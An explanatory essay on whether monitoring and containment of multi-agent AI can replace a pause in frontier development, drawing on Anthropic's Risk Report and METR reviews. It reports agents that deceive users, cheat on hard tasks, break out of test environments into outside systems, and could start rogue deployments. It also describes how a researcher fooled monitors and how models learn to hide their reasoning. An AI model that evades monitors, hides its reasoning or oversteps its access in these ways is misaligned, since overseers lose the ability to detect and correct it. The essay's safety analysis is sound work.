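# Can engineered control of multi-agent AI replace a pause in frontier development?

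## What engineered control and a pause mean

Engineered control is an approach to AI safety in which developers try to prevent serious harm, even from systems with bad aims, by monitoring and containing AI systems and setting rules for how they interact. A pause is a halt to training AI models more capable than today's, by one company or by all of them. Both are responses to the worry that AI systems are gaining ability faster than people are learning to check what they do. Some developers and researchers think good enough control would let companies keep training more capable models. Advocates of a pause expect the safeguards to fail once the systems become more capable than their monitors.

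### Models, agents and groups of agents

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on computer systems, whereas a chatbot answers and then waits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, adds that agents work with little or no human oversight and may hand tasks to other agents.

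A multi-agent system is many agents that share systems, exchange information or divide up work. It can form without planning, as when trading agents from rival firms meet in one market. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Carlini, describes a fairly ordinary planned system, in which 16 copies of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, were assigned to write a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a processor can run. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code inside a container, a sealed-off software environment. To claim a task, an agent wrote a text file into a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control software made the second pick another. No agent was in charge, but some had special jobs, such as removing duplicate code or maintaining the documentation.

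Over two weeks, and for just under $20,000, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code that could compile Linux. They also failed in a way that a lone agent could not. When they first reached the core of Linux, every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents got no further than one. Carlini had to redesign the tests to split the work again. Fortune (2026) reported a larger project, in which the coding company Cursor organised hundreds of agents into planners, workers and judges to build a web browser.

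### Control and alignment

Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims its developer or user did not intend. An agent that breaks into a server to find the answers to its own test is misaligned, even if it has no malice and aims only for a good score. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the relevant intentions may be those of developers, users or society, so a model can serve its user faithfully and still be misaligned with its developer or society.

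Alignment tries to shape the model's own behaviour and goals. Control starts with a finished system, which people monitor and intervene in where needed. Casper and Mindermann use "control" broadly enough to include a filter on a chatbot's replies. Engineered control is the narrower and harder case in which designers assume that the model may be working against the safeguards. Similarly, a bank tries to hire honest staff but also installs cameras, limits who holds keys to the vault and requires two signatures on a large transfer.

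The cameras correspond to monitoring. A monitor is a person, a program or another AI model that reviews agents' actions or reasoning and can raise an alarm or block an action. It may read a model's inputs, its outputs, or its chain of thought, which is the reasoning many models write out before answering. Casper and Mindermann consider monitoring useful and say that nearly all frontier systems have it, though its rigour is very uneven. They also warn that training a model against its monitor's verdicts risks making the monitor less reliable.

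Containment means technical limits on what an agent can reach, such as isolated machines, narrow permissions and restricted internet access. Carlini's agents had no internet access at any point while building a compiler. This hardly hindered them, because a compiler needs nothing from outside, but it would severely limit an agent whose job is to answer email or repair a live service.

Interaction rules, which engineers also call protocol design, limit how agents identify themselves, communicate, delegate and share resources. Carlini's rule of one agent per task is a very simple example. It only keeps well-behaved agents from interfering with each other, and would not stop agents from colluding on something forbidden. Interaction rules are the least mature of the three parts. Casper and Mindermann find that researchers have made progress on conflict and collusion among simpler artificial agents,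 but that nobody has yet applied the techniques to frontier systems.

Control is attractive because developers can use it before alignment is solved. A developer who cannot tell what a model's aims are may still be able to show that the model could do little damage. But unlike the cashiers in the bank comparison, AI models can become much more capable every few months. Whether control works depends on how capable the agents are relative to the safeguards around them, so a safeguard that holds for one model may fail for the next.

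### What would stop in a pause

People use "pause" for several policies, most of which would not affect existing models. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, stresses that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could keep using ChatGPT exactly as before.

In a unilateral pause, one company stops while its rivals carry on. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, and used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. Longer pauses are hard to sustain because every week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. Under a provision in its safety framework since 2025, OpenAI might relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar ones.

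A coordinated pause removes that penalty by having all the leading developers stop together, so it needs a way to check that they have stopped.

A conditional pause starts only when evidence calls for it, typically a test showing that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. In the version that 80,000 Hours describes, the company must then prove that it can keep the model under control, and must stop making the model more powerful until it can. Proving control ends the pause, so the two policies hardly compete. This approach depends heavily on the tests. Casper and Mindermann report that models can now often detect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence.

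A ban forbids a whole class of system with no set end date. The Statement on Superintelligence is the best-known example, published in 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Its signatories want to prohibit AI far beyond human ability until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Even this ban could therefore be lifted, though no company could meet the conditions by itself.

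Pacing means slowing, but not halting, the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Governments could, for example, cap the computing power that a company may use to train a single model and raise the cap gradually. But computing power is only a rough measure of ability. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones after reportedly using a fraction of the computing power.

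### Three versions of the claim

The claim that control can replace a pause has one bold version and two more modest ones, and evidence that refutes one version may not refute another. Control is adequate as long as the best models are below the highest level of capability at which it still prevents a catastrophe.

The bold version of the claim is that control makes a pause unnecessary at any level of capability. Safeguards would always have to stay ahead of the models, however fast the models improved. That is conceivable if each generation of models supplies good enough monitors for the next, but a single generation too capable for its safeguards to control would disprove the claim and might do great harm.

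A second view is that control suffices up to some level of capability. Someone who holds this view can consistently oppose a pause today and support one later, so a conditional pause is the natural policy. But they need to estimate where that level lies and give some reason to think people would notice in time that a model was getting close to it.

The third view is that control works only alongside slower development. Better monitors and tests raise the capability level at which control fails, but people need time to build them. If models improve faster than that, control fails where it might have held at a slower pace. One reply is that AI can speed up the safety work too, and Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* offers some evidence for this. The company gave Claude-powered agents an open research problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger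 one. The aim was to close the gap between what the weak supervisor managed alone and what the strong model did after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. That is impressive, and the question is central to control, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

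### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 statement

The public argument began on 22 March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that has gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange it quickly. Companies and independent experts were to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would then audit.

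Later that year Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on the subject among forecasters, activists and researchers, all of whom thought AI dangerous. According to *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's blog post summarising the debate, none of them would defend the simple six-month pause. One objection, which participants called compute overhang, was that chips would keep improving during the pause, so capability would jump suddenly afterwards instead of progressing gradually. Another was that the most careful companies would be the most likely to comply and so would fall behind the careless ones.

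The participants preferred other options. Some wanted a "surgical" pause that would start just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the most advanced models to study. It would last no longer than the leader's head start over less careful rivals. A leading company could in theory do this alone, but only if it knew how close the danger was and how large its lead was. David Manheim wanted a pause until governments had set up a regulator modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration. Rob Bensinger defended a total stop. Nora Belrose opposed any pause, partly because it would drive work to less cautious countries and partly because alignment seemed to be going well. For example, models could already learn to refuse racist requests. Her critics answered that such training might produce a model that is agreeable to people with power over it but has different underlying goals.

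Nobody settled that point. Engineered control is supposed to make settling it unnecessary, since control that worked would protect people whichever side was right. Manheim thought afterward that the participants differed mostly in their predictions and much less in their values. The same is probably true of the argument over control, which is largely about when control will fail.

By 2026 the question was practical, because AI agents were doing much of the work of building AI. As of May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, and the company expected human review to become the bottleneck if people could not read code as fast as Claude wrote it. Developers were already relying on some form of control. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is the closest thing to an outside assessment of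 how well that control was working. METR examined the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one highly robust against efforts to shut it down. It expected that robustness to grow substantially within months.

In June Anthropic called for a verifiable global pause mechanism to exist before AI can build itself (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published a week later, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". So far, 1,386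 employees of frontier AI companies have signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

The request is much milder than the 2023 one. It names no model, sets no period and does not require anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said in Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later. The biggest change since 2023 was who made the request. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that AI might be safer if everyone slowed down together, but any company or country that slows down alone risks defeat. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing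 with White House officials.

The signatories do not all want the same thing, judging by the personal comments some of them attached. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that the world must coordinate to slow. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, thought pacing would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

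## How separate safeguards add up to a claim that scaling is safe

A company can monitor its agents, run them on isolated machines and set rules for them, and still not know whether these safeguards are enough. To decide, it needs an argument that the safeguards together make a catastrophe unlikely. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power call such an argument a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Because the argument depends on the context, a company with a good case for an agent that writes code on an isolated machine would need an almost entirely new one if it gave the same agent an email account.

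A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. For example, a developer might claim that a model cannot copy itself to outside computers, and offer as evidence that it failed in 50 staged attempts. The developer then has to argue that the test was about as hard as the real task, that the testers gave the model good tools, and that the model was really trying. With AI the argument is often the weak part, because a model that fails a test on purpose produces the same evidence as one that cannot pass it.

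Lee and colleagues explain that the method transfers poorly from older industries. Engineers build an aircraft's control system to a precise specification and can list most of the ways it might fail. Once they have checked it, the case stays largely valid until somebody changes the design. AI developers train a model first and discover its abilities afterwards, and those abilities can change with new tools or further training. There is also often no agreed standard to test against, so developers may argue only that a system is no worse than what people already use.

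Scaling makes this even harder, because a developer must decide whether to scale before the resulting model exists and can be tested.

### Four kinds of argument

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and three co-authors sorted the arguments a developer could make into four kinds: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference.

In an inability argument, the developer argues that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried and nobody tried to stop it. This is the simplest case to make, because the developer doesn't need to know anything about the model's aims. The evidence comes from tests in which people try hard to elicit the dangerous behaviour and fail, so the argument no longer holds once a model produces that behaviour.

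In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might be able to cause the harm, but argues that the safeguards around it would prevent this. The evidence comes mostly from staged attacks, in which a team of people, or a model instructed to misbehave, tries to get past the safeguards while the developer counts how often the attempts succeed. The argument usually also depends on a small inability claim, that the real agents are not much better at finding gaps than the staged attackers.

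In a trustworthiness argument, developers claim that the model could do the harm, and perhaps get past the safeguards, but would not. They support this claim with tests of the model's behaviour, knowledge of how they trained it, and attempts to read its internal workings. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, weakens this argument most.

Deference means relying on another AI system's judgement that the model is safe. It becomes attractive once people can no longer follow the evidence. Before relying on the other system, somebody has to show that it is both honest and competent, probably with a trustworthiness argument.

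Clymer and his co-authors expected developers to rely on the four arguments in roughly that order as models improved. In practice, developers combine them. A combined case looks safer because one argument might hold where another fails, but how much safer depends on whether the arguments (or the safeguards) would fail at the same time.

### Multiplying the layers

Suppose a company runs AI agents one million times a month, and one run in 100,000 contains a serious attempt at something forbidden. That makes 10 attempts a month. A barrier, such as a limit on network access, lets through 10% of attempts, and a monitor misses 20%. An attempt does harm only if it gets past both.

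If the two safeguards fail independently, 2% of attempts (0.1 × 0.2) get past both. Ten attempts a month then produce 0.2 breaches a month, or about one every five months. Independence means that an attempt that gets past the barrier is no more likely than any other to get past the monitor.

There is good reason to doubt that. Skilful attempts are more likely than clumsy ones to beat both safeguards. In the worst case, every attempt that beats the barrier also beats the monitor, so the monitor adds nothing and there is one breach a month instead of 0.2. Testing each safeguard separately would still give the same scores as before, 10% and 20%.

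The general rule is

breaches = attempts × share that beat the barrier × share of those that the monitor also misses.

The two cases differ only in the last term, which is 20% in the first and 100% in the second. To measure it, a developer has to test the monitor on attempts that have already got past the barrier. Ordinary use would produce about a dozen of those a year in this example, which is far too few, so the developer has to stage attempts and hope they resemble real ones.

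Adding safeguards helps less than one might expect if they tend to miss the same attempts. A third layer that misses 10% of attempts, independently of the other two, would cut breaches to 0.02 a month, or about one every four years. If the same skilful attempts beat the third layer too, the company would still have one breach a month. Two monitors built on the same underlying model are probably closer to the second case than the first.

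The number of attempts is also uncertain, because the company mostly learns of attempts by catching them. If its monitor catches eight in a month, the true total is ten if the monitor misses 20% and twenty if it misses 60%. The total also grows with use, so a company that runs ten times as many agents needs safeguards that let through a tenth of the share of attempts they did before, just to keep the number that get through the same.

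Whether 0.2 breaches a month is tolerable depends on what a breach does. That rate may be tolerable if a breach only leaks a password. It would be far too high if each breach could start a rogue deployment that nobody could shut down, because the chance of at least one breach in a year is about 91%. A developer would therefore have to show either that its layers are much better than these or that very few breaches could lead to anything irreversible.

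### Agents that learn from one another

So far the ten attempts have been independent. But agents in a multi-agent system may share notes, memory or messages, and if they do, a gap that one agent finds is open to the rest.

Suppose the ten attempts happen one after another, and each has the same 2% chance of getting past both safeguards until one succeeds. Every later attempt that month then uses the same gap and also succeeds. The chance of any breach in a month stays at 18%, but the expected number of breaches rises from 0.2 to just over one a month, because a month with any breach now has between five and six on average. If nobody has closed the gap by the next month, all ten of that month's attempts succeed. This happens even though the barrier and the monitor started out fully independent. It could be worse if agents also share what did not work.

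Agents can fail together without exchanging anything. Copies of one model tend to approach a problem the same way, as Carlini's 16 agents did when they all hit the same bug. If one copy happens to find a weakness in a monitor, other copies may well find it too.

Similarity also helps the defenders, who can search for the same behaviour everywhere once they have caught one example. It also supports an argument that a model making many attempts is bound to get caught, though this again depends on the attempts being independent. If a monitor misses 20% of attempts, the chance that it misses ten independent ones is about one in ten million. If all ten take the same form, and the monitor either recognises that form or does not, the chance is 20%.

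### The claims in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains an argument of this kind in its section on misalignment, which covers the company's models as of 15 July, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. Anthropic assesses the risk that an AI with powerful access inside an organisation might use that access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. It considers eight pathways. Six start inside the AI company: a model holds back effort on safety research, actively undermines that research, plants flaws in code for future models to use, corrupts their training data, copies itself to outside computers, or keeps a rogue deployment going. In the other two, a model undermines research at rival AI developers or decisions in major governments.

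Anthropic then divides misalignment into three types: known, unknown but pervasive (it would appear across a wide range of situations), and unknown and context-dependent (its triggers are so narrow that testing could miss it). The risk from each type is the probability that the misalignment exists, times the expected harm if it does, times the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The total risk is the sum over the three types. This is the same kind of multiplication as with the barrier and the monitor, but Anthropic uses phrases such as "low" and "somewhat likely" instead of numbers.

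Eight claims fill in the terms. The right-hand column below gives the main support for each.

| | Claim | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Limited capability |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Alignment evidence |
| 3 | Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows of is very unlikely | Alignment evidence |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low | Alignment evidence and limited capability |
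| 5 | Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Safeguards |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Safeguards |
| 7 | The list of threats is good enough | Judgement that the list is complete |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose is low | Difficulty of the attack and lack of motive |

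Covert capabilities, in Claim 1, are abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. The evidence that models lack them is their poor performance on tests of reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their chain of thought, and disguising what they do. In a pilot report on the older Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) could still point to a much broader inability, arguing that the model was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, Claude models later broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions that involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Task length no longer limits models much, so the inability argument now depends mostly on their being bad at hiding their reasoning and actions.

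Claims 2 to 4 rest on the alignment evidence. Anthropic argued that the harm from known misalignment was low, because the models seemed to be overdoing their assigned tasks rather than pursuing a hidden goal. It could not argue that the probability was low, because it had already seen its models misbehave. When it published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of one relevant incident, which happened while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Mythos 5.

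Anthropic combines four lines of evidence for Claim 3: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. It rates severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each line alone, and "very unlikely" on all four together. The greater confidence is reasonable if the four lines could be wrong for different reasons. But several of them depend on bad behaviour having been visible when it occurred, so a model that was good at hiding it would undermine all of those lines at once.

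The safeguards appear in Claims 5 and 6 and include automated review of agents' logs after the fact, isolated environments, human review of code changes, and programs that block some actions immediately. For most reversible harms inside the company, Anthropic reasons in four steps that a model trying to cause harm would probably need many attempts, many of those would probably happen where they are monitored, staff would probably detect at least one, and they would then probably stop the harm. Anthropic puts no numbers on this. If "probably" meant 80% at each step, and the steps were independent, all four would hold only 41% of the time. Each step would need to be about 95% reliable to bring that above 80%. The third step relies on the argument that many attempts are bound to get caught, which is weaker when the attempts resemble one another.

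There is also some direct evidence about how well developers notice incidents. Anthropic's first search for test runs in which its models might have reached the internet missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth break-in (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The break-in happened in January, and Anthropic identified it in August. In its October filing to sell shares to the public, the company acknowledged that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour.

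### How much depends on Claim 1

Anthropic acknowledges that if Claim 1 is false, many of the other claims fail with it. A model with strong covert capabilities would weaken all three supports for the argument: capability, alignment and safeguards. It could deliberately do badly in capability tests, behave well in alignment tests, and hide its attempts from the monitors. The three supports are therefore not independent, and the argument has the same problem as the barrier and the monitor in the example, where a single skilful attempt beats both.

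Anthropic lists four limitations. Models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects. Models' abilities and inclinations may also change suddenly with scale. This last limitation matters most for further training, because Claim 3 relies partly on new models resembling old ones.

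In his blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the claims one by one and accepts more of them than his tone suggests. He thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but will become less so. He rejects Claim 6 because, if pervasive misalignment exists undetected, people are unlikely to have prevented harm from it. He also rejects Claim 7, arguing that a company that explains how it has dealt with eight dangers has shown little about a ninth, because it chose its precautions with those eight in mind. As an example, he cites the recent failures at OpenAI, where much of the damage was incidental and did not come from deliberate sabotage by an AI.

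He also worries that Anthropic knows in advance what its alignment tests measure, so its training may drift towards passing them. Claude raised the same concern when it reviewed the argument, and Anthropic printed that review in the report. This slightly resembles deference, but Claude was criticising the case and nobody was relying on it to approve anything.

### From the rating to the decision

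Anthropic concluded that the claims together pointed to a very low risk, but raised its rating from "very low" to "low" because it was less certain than before. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. It planned to keep Model 2 for internal use and was not slowing development broadly.

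Keeping a model inside the company limits misuse by outsiders, but it does little about this danger, because six of the eight pathways begin inside the company, where the model has the most access and does the most sensitive work.

The rating also covers less than the decision did. Anthropic assessed the misalignment risk from its existing models, including the chance that they might corrupt later ones, but not how dangerous the next generation would be in its own right. To get from "our current models are low-risk" to "we can go on training better ones", a developer must also claim that it will notice when the risk stops being low and act on it in time.

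People disagree about whether Anthropic would have to act. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models, had dropped the commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if the company could not show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei, in a reply that thezvi reprinted, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. That flexibility could let the company either slow down or continue. By late September, both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, according to Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*.

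### METR's review

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

The reviewers found the report's argument nowhere near good enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

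In Clymer's terms, METR accepted an inability argument and was largely unconvinced by the rest. That is good news about the models of July 2026, but it is weak evidence that control can replace a pause, because the argument depends on limited capability and further training makes models more capable. A defender of control could fairly reply that METR found too little evidence that the safeguards would hold, but did not show that they would fail, and that better monitoring and tests might supply the missing evidence. But a company that wants to justify further scaling by its safeguards has to produce that evidence before its models become too capable for the inability argument to apply.

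This was the second time in a year that METR had agreed with Anthropic's conclusion and faulted its reasoning. In May METR (2026) reviewed a different section of the company's February report, on the risk from AI automating research. It agreed that the risk was very low, but probably would not have done so on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded by its own tests of the model and because no one had publicly reported that the model had automated a major field of research.

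The October review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the company's account of its safeguards and could not test the safeguards themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers state that they changed none of their conclusions. They still had less information than METR (2026) had in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and the company answered more than two dozen of its questions.

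More access would only partly help. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled method for measuring the risk. For example, two reviewers could read the same transcripts and disagree about whether "expected harm is low." Cotra would rather have evaluators produce new evidence, and publish as much of it as possible, than check whether a company's existing argument is coherent.

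METR came closer to this in November. Anthropic gave it extensive nonpublic data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, though it thought the models might already have crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds. For an accompanying study, four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from that study as proprietary. Anthropic has since said that it will give six METR staff employee-like access, though this remains at the company's discretion.

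## Monitoring what agents do

One of METR's doubts about Anthropic's safeguards concerned the company's monitoring. Control arguments rely heavily on monitoring because it reduces an agent's usefulness only slightly. Isolated machines and narrow permissions stop an agent from doing some of its work, while a monitor can let it do almost anything and step in only when something goes wrong. Monitoring works only if there is a record of the agent's behaviour, somebody reads it, and somebody acts on it in time.

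### From the record to the response

An agent leaves records of its actions on computer systems, its messages to people or other agents, and its written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes tests of monitors that could see only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. OpenAI lets its own monitors see everything. Actions alone are usually enough to reveal something as destructive as wiping a database. They are much less help against a model that does poor work on purpose, because a deliberate mistake looks the same as an honest one, though the reasoning may show whether it was deliberate.

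Another AI model usually reads what the agents write, since they produce far more text than people could read. At OpenAI, a first monitor that errs on the side of flagging too much passes cases to a second, and the system gives each case a priority. For the top priority, P0, the system pages the security team, who can stop the agent, while less urgent cases wait.

Review can come before or after an action. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a second model called Auto-review checks certain commands before an agent can run them outside its sealed-off environment, and blocks any that look unsafe. Reviewing commands first can prevent harm rather than just detect it, but the agent has to wait for each decision.

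Four quantities describe how well monitoring works. Coverage is the share of agents' activity that the monitor sees. The miss rate is the share of misbehaviour within that activity that it fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless activity that it flags. Delay is the time between an action and an effective response. A monitor that covers 90% of activity and misses 20% of the misbehaviour it sees will catch at least 72% of all misbehaviour, provided agents misbehave no more often when unmonitored.

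A correct alarm can be useless if it comes too late. In the Hugging Face incident, at least a week passed before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI has since written that safeguards need to operate as fast as the agents do.

### Why rare events make false alarms costly

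The company in the earlier example runs its agents a million times a month. Ten of those runs involve serious attempts, and its monitor misses 20% of these attempts. If the monitor also raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless runs, it will flag eight real attempts and about 10,000 harmless runs, so only one alarm in 1,250 is real. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes almost 1,700 hours a month, which is full-time work for about ten people. Each of them would see a real attempt less than once a month. They would probably stop reading carefully long before they saw one, and a test of the monitor alone would not reveal this.

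The company could have a second, more careful monitor check the first one's alarms. If the second monitor dismisses 99% of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses 10% of the real ones, about 100 false alarms and seven real ones remain. People can check those in 18 hours, but the company catches seven attempts in ten instead of eight.

OpenAI handles the same trade-off by grading the severity of behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitor or deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI used the new model to rerun the last step of 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with simulated tools. Its monitor rated 34 of them level 3 or above, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It rated nearly 14%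 of the tasks level 1 or 2, far too many for people to check one by one.

Level 4 has only gone off by mistake or in staged tests. This is probably because no OpenAI agent has yet had such a plan, but a monitor that missed every real case would produce the same record.

### METR's study of four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report is the best evidence on how monitoring worked in practice in early 2026. Between 16 February and 16 March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to confidential information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole rather than a single model at its release, because companies may use agents internally for some time before the public hears of them.

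The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact their own confidential information or leave the exercise without a public announcement. METR admits leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment. It did so partly because it needs good relations with the companies. The report may therefore be a little more favorable to the companies than an audit they could not leave.

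METR organised its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means covers the harmful things agents are able to do, motive covers whether they might try, and opportunity covers whether they could succeed despite the safeguards.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. For one test, a METR researcher wrote 32 strategies for subverting Anthropic's monitoring, half good and half bad. Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance at telling the good from the bad, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026).

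As for motive, METR collected 44 incidents in which agents knowingly went against their users' intentions. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the job, or to look as though they had. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of an agent doing something egregious to gain long-term power. The most likely motive for a rogue deployment was therefore fairly mundane, such as wanting more computing power to complete a task.

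The evidence on opportunity came partly from what the companies told METR and partly from an experiment. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misaligned Claude. With modest effort, he disabled or fooled the monitors. He suspected that the system still had between 5 and 20 basic weaknesses that agents could find, though Anthropic fixed one weakness he had reported within a day. He thought the monitoring could not be relied on to catch any particular rogue action. But an agent would need many actions to achieve anything significant, and Rein estimated that staff would catch it within days, or weeks at most. They could then find and undo most of what it had done.

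Monitors at the four companies varied in quality but had caught many real cases of harmful behaviour. METR thought agents could plausibly have started small, fragile rogue deployments, each using roughly the computing power available to the employee whose agent started it. Agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation.

How reassuring this is depends on how much of an agent's reasoning the monitors can read. They could not read Rein's private notes and brainstorming, but they can read much of a model's thinking. METR believed that the monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had been able to read these, so it judged that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat. METR was also confident because none of the four companies' best models could carry out a long chain of step-by-step reasoning without writing it down. A model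 that could do so would be in a position more like Rein's, because it could hide more of its reasoning from the monitors.

### Whether written reasoning stays readable

Researchers knew early on that this advantage might not last. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues called readable reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for safety in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) gave one reason for optimism at the time. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to tell that the model had used it.

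That protection could fail if a model became able to do the task without writing anything, or learned to write one thing while working out another.

In March 2026 the second danger looked remote. OpenAI had begun measuring how well models could obey a rule about their own reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word, and announced the result in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters. An earlier model, told not to write "XOR", wrote it several times, noticed the mistake, and wrote it four more times. Further training by trial and reward seemed to make models even worse at this.

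Six months later, Astra was much better at it. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on tests by OpenAI and by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning obeys an imposed rule (OpenAI, 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Reasoning obeys an imposed rule (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem solved without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
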